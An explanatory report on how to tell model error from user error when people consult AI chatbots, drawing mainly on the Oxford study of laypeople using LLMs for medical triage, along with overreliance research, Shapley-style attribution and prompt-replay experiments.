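# Whose failure is it? Separating model error from user error when people use AI to find and judge information

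## What does it mean to say that the model failed, or that the user did?

People now ask AI systems what a rash might be, whether a landlord may keep a deposit, or which court decision supports an argument. Most of these people use a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to reply to whatever a person types. Answering such a question is an *information task*, a task that produces an answer, a judgement or a decision based on information. On a number of these tasks, researchers have found that the model does well when they give it the whole problem, but people who work on the same problem with the model's help do much worse, and sometimes no better than people without it.

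Something is lost between the model and the user's final answer. The cause may be the model, how people ask, or how they interpret the reply, and it is often a mixture. Researchers in medicine, psychology and human–computer interaction have developed ways to tell these causes apart. They draw heavily on human factors, the older study of how people work with machines, where the same problem came up in cockpits and control rooms. Researchers disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "the model failed" and "the user failed" mean.

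### The stages of an exchange

Suppose a 58-year-old man had a knee operation three weeks ago. His calf has ached for two days and is swollen and warm. He tells a chatbot that his calf is sore and asks how to treat a pulled muscle. The chatbot recommends rest, ice and gentle stretching. He follows the advice and stays at home. In fact he has a blood clot in a deep vein, which can travel to the lungs, and he should have seen a doctor that day.

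Information can drop out of this exchange at five points:

1. **What he knows.** He knows about the operation and can feel that the leg is warm. He has no idea that either fact bears on a sore calf.
2. **What he writes.** The operation, the swelling and the warmth all stay out of the message, and a guess at the diagnosis goes in.
3. **What the model answers or asks.** It could have asked about swelling or recent surgery. It produced treatment advice for the condition he named.
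4. **What he takes from the answer.** He reads the advice as confirmation that he has pulled a muscle, although the reply covered only how to treat one.
5. **What he decides.** He stays at home, and does not look again at the hospital leaflet in his kitchen drawer that warns about clots.

The usual names for failures refer to different points on this list. A *model error* is an output that is wrong or misleading given the information the model had. If the man had mentioned the operation and the swelling, advice to stretch the leg would be a plain model error. Given the message he actually sent, whether the model made an error depends on the standard applied. The reply is a sound answer to the question he asked. But a nurse on a telephone line would have asked a few questions before answering, and anyone who expects the same of a medical chatbot will count its failure to ask them as a model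 error.

A *prompting failure* is a prompt (whatever the user types) that leaves out or distorts what the model needs to answer well. The most common kind is *underspecification*, which means omitting information that the right answer depends on. The man's message is underspecified because it omits the swelling, and it also distorts the problem by steering the model towards the wrong diagnosis. Calling this a prompting failure describes the message and doesn't blame the man. He could hardly have known which facts to include, and he would have had less need to ask if he had known.

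*Overreliance* and *underreliance* belong to the last two stages. Overreliance means following the AI's advice more than would give the best expected result, and underreliance means following it less. If the chatbot had urged him to see a doctor and he had shrugged it off as the usual caution, that would probably have been underreliance. Researchers can rarely observe what result it was reasonable to expect, so they tend to score what happened. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) counts overreliance whenever a user works an AI response containing made-up content (a hallucination) into an answer, and underreliance whenever a user disregards a factual response. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's replies, had 77 people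 do three tasks with the chatbot, and measured how far the misinformation influenced their final answers.

Such measures are easy to apply, but they count a reasonable decision to trust the AI as overreliance whenever the AI turns out to be wrong. Someone who follows a source that is right nineteen times in twenty will sometimes be misled, but would do worse by ignoring it. So it helps to also look at how often the same people follow the AI when it is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports both rates for questions on which the model had low confidence. Participants who saw the model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the model was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Together, these rates suggest something neither would show alone, that people mostly went along with the model and were only somewhat able to tell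 its good answers from its bad ones.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of this vocabulary goes back to 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into four categories, including use, misuse and disuse. *Use* means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead operators to stop monitoring the machine or can bias their decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by frequent false alarms. Designers often cause this problem by forgetting how rare the danger is. If a fault occurs in one check out of a thousand and the alarm sounds wrongly in one check out of a hundred, operators will hear about ten false alarms for every real one and will learn to ignore them all.

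The fourth word, *abuse*, refers to designers automating a function, and managers installing the result, without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's overreliance may result from someone's design decision. On their account, responsibility for a failure can therefore lie with designers and managers, as well as with the machine or its user.

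This older writing, including Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), treats misuse as inadvertent. Lee and See describe misuse and disuse as flawed partnerships between people and automation. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

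Writers on AI have since given "misuse" nearly the opposite sense. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) defines it as the deliberate use of AI tools in ways that may cause harm, together with attacks on the tools themselves, and excludes accidents and cases where a system invents facts with no "discernible actor involved". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reserve the term for a user who intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Their other three categories are misalignment (the AI knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend), mistakes (the AI causes harm without knowing it) and structural risks (harm arises from many parties interacting, with no single one at fault). The case of the man with the sore calf fits "mistakes" best, but that category describes what the AI did, and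 none of the four covers a user's honest error. The omission is understandable in a paper about catastrophes, and Shah and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive, but it means that the scheme leaves out half of this report's subject when applied to everyday use.

European law gives *misuse* a meaning in between. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from human behaviour that one could reasonably foresee, with no need for malice. The provider specifies the intended purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so whether the man misused his chatbot would depend largely on what the company had written about it. It is clearest to reserve *misuse* for use outside a system's intended or permitted purpose, and to treat overreliance as a separate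 term. A person can then misuse a chatbot and still get an excellent answer, or rely on it far too much while using it exactly as intended.

### Three questions in one

People who ask whose fault a failure was may want to know what caused it (that is, what change would have prevented it), where a remedy would work best, or who should be held responsible. These questions have different answers more often than one might think.

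In the invented case, the man would probably have avoided harm if he had mentioned the swelling, if the chatbot had asked about it, or if he had reread the leaflet. These three omissions are about equal as causes, but correcting them would take different amounts of work. A developer can change a chatbot once for everybody, while a campaign to teach patients which symptoms to report has to succeed with each patient separately. The best remedy may even involve something that nobody would list as a cause of the untreated clot. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) discusses small frictions in the interface, such as an extra click or a disclaimer at a critical moment, which slow a user down without changing the model. An extra click might have sent the man back to the leaflet.

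Courts do not decide who should answer for a failure from the causal facts alone. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the British case of *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, in which a person had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after breathing asbestos both at work and in the general environment. Exposure at work had raised the risk by only about 18%, while a common legal rule of thumb requires a doubling. The UK Supreme Court nonetheless assigned full responsibility to the exposure at work because it had "materially increased the risk".

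Some philosophers think that responsibility follows causation, so that a person who is more to blame must have contributed more to causing the harm. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) disagree in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*. One of their examples is a crash between a driver who is texting and a driver who is watching the road. Most people would blame the first driver more, even though there would have been no collision without either car. They argue that other things that come in degrees can justify such judgements, such as how much damage each person's act produced. For chatbots, these might include who knew of the danger, who could have easily prevented it, and what the provider had promised. Medical-device standards partly separate the questions of cause and blame by using the term "use error" rather than "user error", which avoids presuming that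 the user is at fault.

### Why causal shares need not be unique

Even the purely causal question has a catch. Suppose that researchers test two models, a weak and a strong one, with two kinds of prompt, and find these (invented) rates of success:

| | Vague prompt | Clear prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak model** | 40% | 45% |
| **Strong model** | 60% | 90% |

Going from the weak model with a vague prompt to the strong model with a clear one raises success by 50 points, from 40% to 90%. How much of that gain is due to the model depends on which change the researchers make first. If they change the model first, success rises to 60%, so the model accounts for 20 points and the prompt for the remaining 30. If they change the prompt first, success rises only to 45%, so the prompt accounts for 5 points and the model for 45. Both calculations are correct. They differ by 25 points because a clear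 prompt adds 30 points with the strong model but only 5 with the weak one, and those extra 25 points appear only when both changes are in place.

Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, deal with exactly this situation, in which an output changes because both the input and the "mechanism" that processes it have changed. One of their examples is a credit score that jumps within a year, either because the bank has a new scoring model or because the customer has become richer. They note that the dependence on order "introduces arbitrariness", and they remove it with the *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. One works out each factor's contribution in every possible order and takes the average. With two factors there are only two orders:

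- Model: ½ × [(60 − 40) + (90 − 45)] = ½ × (20 + 45) = 32.5 points
- Prompt: ½ × [(45 − 40) + (90 − 60)] = ½ × (5 + 30) = 17.5 points

The argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only division with all four properties one might want, which Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) list in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*. The shares add up to the total, and they do not depend on the order in which the factors are considered. A factor that never makes a difference gets nothing. The shares also behave linearly, so doubling the outcome doubles each share. However, the Shapley value simply splits the remaining 25 points in half, giving the model 20 plus 12.5 and the prompt 5 plus 12.5.

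Averaging the two gains to get 32.5 points is a fair convention, but it does not uncover a true share hidden in the data. The average is also the wrong number for many practical purposes. A company whose customers will keep writing vague prompts gains 20 points by buying the strong model, while a company with well-trained staff gains 45. The shares also depend on the starting point, since a different weak model or vague prompt would change them all.

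Single failures raise a similar difficulty. Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, which a factor passes if the harm would not have happened without it. Luo and colleagues point out that when two causes interact, both can pass, and the shares of harm attributed to them can add up to well over 100%. Their main example is lung cancer in workers who smoked and also breathed asbestos. The rate was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. Removing smoking would therefore have prevented about 85% of the cancers in the group with both exposures, and removing asbestos about 79%. The *Royal Majesty* looks like a case of this kind, since either a working navigation system or an alert crew would have kept the ship from running aground.

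The table above shows the opposite problem. With the weak model and a vague prompt, 60 conversations in 100 fail. A strong model alone would prevent 20 of these failures, a clear prompt alone would prevent only 5, and the two together would prevent 50. If neither improvement ever makes a right answer wrong, at least 25 of the 60 failures had two faults, either of which was enough to ruin the answer. In those conversations neither the model nor the prompt passes the but-for test, because fixing just one of them would still have left the answer wrong.

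To get shares that add up to 100%, Luo and colleagues have to choose a rule. Theirs gives all the responsibility to a cause that acted alone and half each to two causes that were both active. For the workers, this assigns 52% to smoking, 46% to asbestos and the small remainder to neither. For the 60 failed conversations, it assigns about 54% to the model, 29% to the prompt and 17% to neither, since that 17% would have failed in any case. The first two figures match the Shapley numbers, 32.5 and 17.5 out of 60, but this doesn't independently confirm them, because both methods split the shared part evenly.

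Other rules are in use, and some are plainly bad. Luo and colleagues mention online advertisers who credit a sale to the last advert the customer clicked, whatever came before it. It is easy to make a similar mistake with chatbots. The user makes the final decision, so anyone who looks only at the last step will always blame the user.

Baron and colleagues doubt that a better theory of causation could settle the matter. Some theories measure how necessary a cause was and others how close it came to being sufficient, and the two can rank the same causes in opposite ways. In a forest fire started by lightning, the oxygen was more necessary than the lightning, since a careless smoker might have started the fire anyway. But the lightning came much closer to being sufficient, since forests are always full of oxygen and seldom burn. Baron and colleagues conclude that causation in a particular case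 does not come in degrees, which other philosophers dispute, but they find it plausible that one factor can be a stronger cause than another across a population. Their argument therefore does not affect the four success rates or the differences between them. It casts doubt only on the further claim that a given bad answer was, for example, 65% the model's doing.

### Three scores

Most studies begin with three scores on the same set of tasks. The *user-alone baseline* is how well people do without the model, and the *AI-alone baseline* is how well the model does when researchers give it the whole task directly. *Joint performance* is how well the person's final answer scores when they work with the model. If the joint score beats the user-alone baseline, the AI has helped. If it falls short of the AI-alone baseline, the exchange has lost something the model could have supplied. A joint score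 above both baselines is called *complementarity*, which designers of such systems usually hope for.

The scores for people alone and AI alone need careful interpretation. People tested "alone" usually have some help. In the Oxford medical study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the comparison group could use an internet search or anything else they would normally turn to at home. An AI-alone score usually comes from giving the model a complete and orderly description of the problem. In the invented case, that would be a paragraph mentioning the operation, the swelling and the warmth, which the man was unable to write. A model can score very well on such descriptions and still be poor at noticing that a message leaves out something important, because the test doesn't measure this.

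For the same reason, the gap between the AI-alone score and the joint score does not measure user error. It combines the effects of facts people left out, questions the model did not ask, good advice people ignored and any bad advice they followed. Researchers need a further measurement to separate these. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, for example, splits the joint score by whether the model was right. Seeing the model's two candidate answers raised people's accuracy well above the baseline when the model was right, but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong.

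## Why can a model that knows the answer leave its users no better off?

The most detailed evidence on this comes from health questions, which people often ask chatbots. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on when to seek care, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. In their Oxford study, Bean and colleagues asked people to make that decision and kept the conversations, which show roughly where the right answers were lost.

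### The Oxford experiment

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and their combined lists became the answer key. Each scenario also contained irrelevant details of the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

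Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers), and participants did not know which model they had. The control group used their usual sources, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through at most two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group. Participants chose a course of action and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list.

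The researchers gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions, as an AI-alone baseline. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts its success rate at no more than about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for blind guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

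The chatbots helped people no more than a search engine did, and people who used them did worse at naming conditions. The experiment does not show whether a chatbot is better than no help, because the control group also had help.

### Two losses

To find out what happened between the first score and the last, Bean and colleagues extracted every condition that a chatbot had mentioned to its user. This adds a middle score, and with it one can work out how much each model lost before and after it mentioned a relevant condition:

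| | Model given the full scenario | Model mentions a relevant condition to the user | User's final answer includes one | Points lost before the mention | Points lost after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% | 29 | at least 31 |
| **Llama 3** | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% | 32 | at least 32 |
| **Command R+** | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% | 18 | at least 38 |

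With GPT-4o, about three in ten of the answers the model could have supplied never came up in the conversation. Of those that did, nearly half were missing from the user's final answer. More users than this may have seen a relevant condition and left it out, because the second figure is net of any users who thought of a relevant condition the chatbot never mentioned.

Command R+ had the lowest score alone and the highest in conversation. The middle scores have margins of error of about six points, so this reversal may be due to chance. Either way, it didn't help the model's users, who named slightly fewer relevant conditions on average than users of the other two models.

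People have drawn different conclusions from these numbers. In *SymptomAI*, a large Google study of people with real symptoms, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) attribute the fall from about 95% to 34.5% largely to "incomplete or misrepresented information provided by nonexperts". That can explain only the loss that occurs before the chatbot mentions the right answer, which is half of the total or less. On the Oxford team's project page, Bean and colleagues put more of the blame on the chatbots, writing that they "provide inaccurate and inconsistent answers". The University of Oxford's announcement fits the data better. It lists three problems: users often did not know what to tell the chatbot, small changes in a question led to very different answers, and users struggled to separate good information from bad.

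Given the full scenario, the models chose the correct course of action in only 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. The models alone fell about 44 points short of perfect accuracy, and accuracy was at least 12 points lower still when people used them. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and the model with users was not statistically significant. The idea of a model that knows the answer fits naming conditions well, but it fits choosing a course of action much less well because most of the shortfall there is model error.

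### Did people ignore good advice?

Some of the second loss surely came from people who got the right answer and disregarded it, but the chatbots also gave them wrong answers to choose from. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Users then named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were right. Blind picks from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users' own judgement added less than five percentage points.

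Suppose a chatbot mentions two conditions, only one of them relevant, and the user picks one at random to write down. The user then misses the relevant condition half the time. Half of GPT-4o's 65.7% is about 33%, which is close to the score its users actually got. Real conversations were more varied than this, but a loss of this size can occur without anyone rejecting good advice, if people can't tell which part of the advice is good.

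The scoring may have slightly exaggerated the loss. The researchers asked for all relevant conditions and did not penalise wrong ones, so a user could have matched the chatbot's score by copying out every condition it mentioned. Someone who worried about both meningitis and migraine but wrote down only migraine lost the point, although in real life they might still have gone to hospital because of the worry about meningitis. But the question about what to do did not have this problem, and the chatbot users did no better than the control group on that either.

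The chatbots may also have contributed to users' poor choices. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) examined how they handled the conversation. Two experts rated twelve of the Oxford dialogues using an instrument with which medical schools assess applicants' skills with patients. The experts did not know which model they were reading or whether the user had ended up with the right answer. The chatbots were polite and mostly left users free to decide, but they did badly at "structuring", which covers getting the essential information from a patient and giving information back in a form that suits the patient.

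In one of these dialogues, a user had suffered from bad abdominal pain for months and had vomited twice in the past week. The chatbot first called the symptoms "likely to be short-lived" and later "a cause for concern", without explaining the change. When the user asked whether they needed to see someone that day, the chatbot replied that it could find no relevant information, and it gave much the same reply when they asked again. The user knew what they needed to find out and asked twice, so it would be hard to call this a prompting failure. However, Amelung and colleagues chose the longest conversations from only two scenarios, and long conversations probably have more problems than most.

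### What users wrote and what came back

Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of these 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked and sometimes unprompted. In the other nine, the chatbot only ever got a partial account. For example, one user with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which may point to gallstones.

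Information was missing in nine of the 30 conversations, which is close to the share of answers that GPT-4o and Llama 3 lost before mentioning a relevant condition. But 30 conversations are too few to show that missing information explains all of that loss, and the same transcripts contain plenty of model errors. In two cases, a chatbot gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, one of which was "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line, although all the participants were in the UK.

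In the most striking example, two people using GPT-4o had the same scenario, about bleeding around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only one of the users mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is the best-known warning sign of this kind of bleed, so the other user's omission may have contributed to the difference in advice.

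Even so, a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario. Anyone with medical training who read either message would have wanted to know how the headache began. The advice to lie down in a dark room was a model error, whether or not the missing word led to it.

Users' own habits also affected the result. Several mainly asked closed questions, such as whether a symptom could be related to stress, which limited how useful the chatbot's replies could be. Two seem to have trusted the chatbot because it came across as a confident person. One deliberately held back some symptoms to check the chatbot's suggestions against them later. A researcher counting omissions would record this as a prompting failure, although it is a fairly sensible way to test a source. Some users also corrected the chatbot when it went wrong.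 In a case of renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, and the user steered it back to the right conclusion.

### Tests without people

Developers usually test a medical model on exam questions before they release it. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a widely used set based on medical licensing exams, and found that the models' scores were largely unrelated to the results of the people who had used them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer on the matching scenario. This may be because an exam question comes with the relevant facts already selected and a short list of possible answers.

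A more promising substitute is the *simulated user*, a language model that plays the part of the person. The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge and consult each of the three models about a given scenario, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. That is far above the real participants' score but far below the 94.9% that the models reached when they saw the scenario directly. Accuracy evidently drops when a case passes through a conversation, even if the user isn't bored or in a hurry. Some of that drop may come from the instructions, which told the simulated patient to use plain language and keep its messages reasonably short.

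Simulated users did not have trouble with the same scenarios as real ones, so a developer could not correct for their inflated average. The researchers fitted a line predicting people's scores on each scenario from simulated users' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario on which simulated users did ten points better was also ten points easier for people. For choosing a course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were all slightly below zero, so the simulation was no guide to where people would fail. The simulated users also varied far too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten of them chose the right course of action or none did.

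These slopes have wide margins of error because they come from only ten scenarios. The experiment also tested only one simulator with one set of instructions, so it doesn't prove that simulation cannot work. Researchers are still trying to improve it. *SIM-UT* (2026), for example, is a framework that uses simulated users to evaluate medical triage chatbots. But in June 2026, Marvin Kopka, a Berlin researcher who studies symptom checkers, still listed the quality of simulated patients among the field's open questions. For now, a good result with simulated users is weak evidence that a chatbot will help real ones.

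In the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, Adam Mahdi, one of the study's senior authors, says that AI systems for health need tests with a wide range of real users, just as drugs need clinical trials. Cost is not much of an objection to such tests. The participants received £2.25 each, about £3,000 in total, although doctors' and researchers' time would add a good deal. Delay is a bigger problem. The researchers finished collecting data in October 2024 and the paper came out in February 2026, by which time developers had moved on to newer models.

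### How far to trust the comparison

The 94.9% baseline invites the most criticism, because no patient would write the full scenario that the models received. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticizes medical tests of language models more generally for beginning only after somebody has put the patient's problem into words. Kopka (2026), in *Vergleich von Ersteinschätzungssystemen* ("Comparison of initial assessment systems"), sets out five levels of evaluation that become more realistic and harder to control: cases written by experts, cases written from the patient's point of view, studies with users, real past cases, and use in practice. The Oxford baseline belongs to the first level and the users' score to the third, so the gap between them includes any accuracy lost in moving from a doctor's description to a layperson's.

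The scoring rule also favours the models. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, so a model that lists five has more chances to be right than a person who writes down one. For both reasons, 94.9% is better read as an upper limit than as the score a good chatbot should have reached with these users.

This criticism weakens the claim that users wasted 60 points of available help. It does not affect the comparison between the chatbot users and the control group, which had the same scenarios and questions. In one way, the participants had an easier task than patients do, because they had the full description in writing and could have typed out all of it. A real patient has to notice a symptom and remember it before deciding whether to mention it.

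None of the participants was ill. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the urgency and stress of a real emergency. Someone in pain might describe it more fully than a participant paid £2.25 to read about it, and might also keep asking until the answer made sense. But fear could just as well make people worse at both. The control group wasn't ill either, so this objection applies mainly to the absolute scores. It could still affect the comparison between groups if people find it harder to discuss an imaginary pain convincingly in a chat than to look it up.

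Little other research exists to settle the matter. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that studies of symptom checking relied largely on what people said they intended to do, with few observations of what they did.

### Has the gap narrowed since 2024?

All three models in the Oxford study are now old, and the authors describe their results as a lower bound. Newer models do better in exams. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that a Gemini model answered 97.4% of a set of US licensing-exam questions correctly. But the 2024 models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could add only about five points to that score. Any large gain for users would have to come from conversations in which the model finds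 out more from them and gives advice that is easier to act on.

Advice on what to do had much more room to improve, and the evidence on it is mixed. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, ten times each. The best model, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and newer models were not more accurate overall. According to *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, only o4-mini and o4-mini-high did better than laypeople, and even they recognised just half of the cases that people could safely treat at home.

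OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, it gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The researchers also varied the case descriptions, and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that the advice in borderline cases was much more likely to change, mostly to something less urgent, when the description mentioned friends or family who played down the symptoms. A worried patient could easily mention this too. These tests all used written cases, so they don't directly measure what users would have done with the advice.

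A newer model may not give safer health advice. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined people's real health conversations with ChatGPT in four countries of the Global South. The share of high-risk answers rose with each step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have brought more serious problems to the newer models, which would raise that share even if the models had improved.

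*SymptomAI* is the largest of the later studies with lay users and comes closest to testing the first of the two losses. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app described their own symptoms to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as consumer chatbots normally do, and the other four drew out more information through questions or a longer exchange. Breda and colleagues checked the results against diagnoses that some participants had received from a health professional. Those four chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one.

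The researchers also gave the conversations to doctors, who listed possible diagnoses. In a sample of 517 cases, the model's list of five contained the reported diagnosis significantly more often than the doctors' lists did. This is a fairer baseline than a complete vignette, because the doctors worked from exactly what the patient had told the chatbot. The result suggests that when the model missed a diagnosis, it was often because the conversation contained too little information. However, the doctors could not ask their own questions, which might have drawn out different information. Participants also reported the diagnoses themselves, and only 1,228 of the 13,917 supplied one.

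*SymptomAI* does not cover the second loss. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses, not what the user concluded from it, and a list that long gives the user even more to choose from than the Oxford participants had. An earlier Google project on chatbots that ask for context, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), ran a randomised study with 130 people, but it measured which chatbot they preferred and how the conversations went.

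Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full Oxford comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is not known whether the gap has narrowed for users. One of two trials that could help, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but its results do not appear to be out. It compares people who use the Chinese model DeepSeek with people who use a search engine. It also records each person's first guess without any help, a baseline the Oxford study lacked.

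The other trial responds directly to the finding that laypeople did worse with chatbots than with a web search. Lahore University of Management Sciences began *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* in July 2026 and is due to finish it a year later. In the trial, 220 people work through medical scenarios with GPT-4o. To address the first loss, one version of the chatbot is instructed to ask about the patient's history before it suggests anything. To address the second, it must also end with a fixed summary of the possible conditions, how likely each one is and what to do next. The control group gets the standard chatbot. If people do better with the new version, the researchers will not be able to tell from the final scores alone whether the questions or the summary helped. They would also have to record which conditions the chatbot mentioned along the way,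 as Bean and colleagues did.

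## How much of the result depends on how people ask?

Many of the Oxford participants gave the chatbot only part of the information it needed. But each message went to a single model, so the transcripts do not show whether another model would have handled the same message well, or whether the same model would have done well with a better message. Researchers can investigate both questions with *prompt replay*, in which they take the prompts that people wrote for one model, run them unchanged on another, and compare the results.

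### Keeping the prompt and changing the model

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) used replay to find out why people get better results from a better model. In December 2023, each participant saw a target picture and was asked to reproduce it by describing it to an image generator. Participants had 25 minutes, had to make at least ten attempts, and could win an $8 bonus if their best image was among the top fifth. The analysis covers 1,893 people.

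The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 secretly rewrote their prompts. Participants did not know which version they had. For every prompt, the researchers generated ten images, used a program that compares the content of pictures to measure how similar each was to the target, and averaged the results.

People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on this measure than people with DALL-E 2, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, so the gain could have come from the model, the prompts or both. Jahani and colleagues therefore ran both groups' prompts on both models. Measured from DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts, the gains were:

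| | Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | Prompts written for DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Run on DALL-E 2** | 0 | 0.0020 |
| **Run on DALL-E 3** | 0.0084 | 0.0164 |

They then split the total gain into two parts:

- Model effect = old prompts on the new model − old prompts on the old model = 0.0084, or 51% of the gain
- Prompting effect = new prompts on the new model − old prompts on the new model = 0.0079, or about 49%

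This calculation changes the model first and the prompts second. In the opposite order, prompting accounts for only 12% of the improvement and the model for 88%, because the new prompts did hardly any better than the old ones on DALL-E 2. The gain of 0.0020 may be due to chance. The longer descriptions helped mainly when the model could act on them. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, is about 30% for prompting and 70% for the model.

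The order that Jahani and colleagues chose does fit a common situation, in which a company upgrades its model and its staff then learn to use it. Such a company would get only about half of the possible gain until its staff changed how they wrote prompts. That figure is rough because the prompting effect, which comes from comparing two different groups of people, is much less precise than the model effect, which comes from running the same prompts on two models. Judging by the prompting effect's reported p-value (0.024), prompting's share of the gain could be anything from about a tenth to nearly two-thirds.

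The hidden rewriting erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3. GPT-4 often added details missing from the target picture or slightly changed the person's request. Someone who saw only the user's prompt and the final image would probably have blamed the user or the image model, though much of the fault lay in the rewriting step the provider had added.

These results don't transfer easily to information tasks. The participants had the right answer in front of them throughout, so they could see that a tree was missing from the generated image and mention it in the next prompt. A man with a blood clot who gets advice about a pulled muscle sees nothing wrong with it. The image generator also had no memory and could not ask questions, so the study could not capture errors that arise in conversation. Jahani and colleagues point out that they studied one kind of AI and one upgrade. Both models date from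 2023 or earlier, and the 49% is a share of an improvement in pictures, so it is a poor guide to how many of a current chatbot's wrong answers are due to bad prompts.

### The same task in one message or several

A conversation is harder to replay, because what a person types next depends on the model's last reply. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) instead kept the information the same and changed how it arrived. They collected 600 tasks that contained everything the model needed and cut each one into pieces. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long it will take until he has 60. In the divided version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and later messages give the numbers one at a time.

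A user simulated by GPT-4o-mini had all the pieces and chose which to reveal next. The model under test was not told that more information was coming. The researchers compared this with sending everything in one message, either as the original task or as a bulleted list of the pieces. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, maths and summarising documents, and ran each task ten times in each form.

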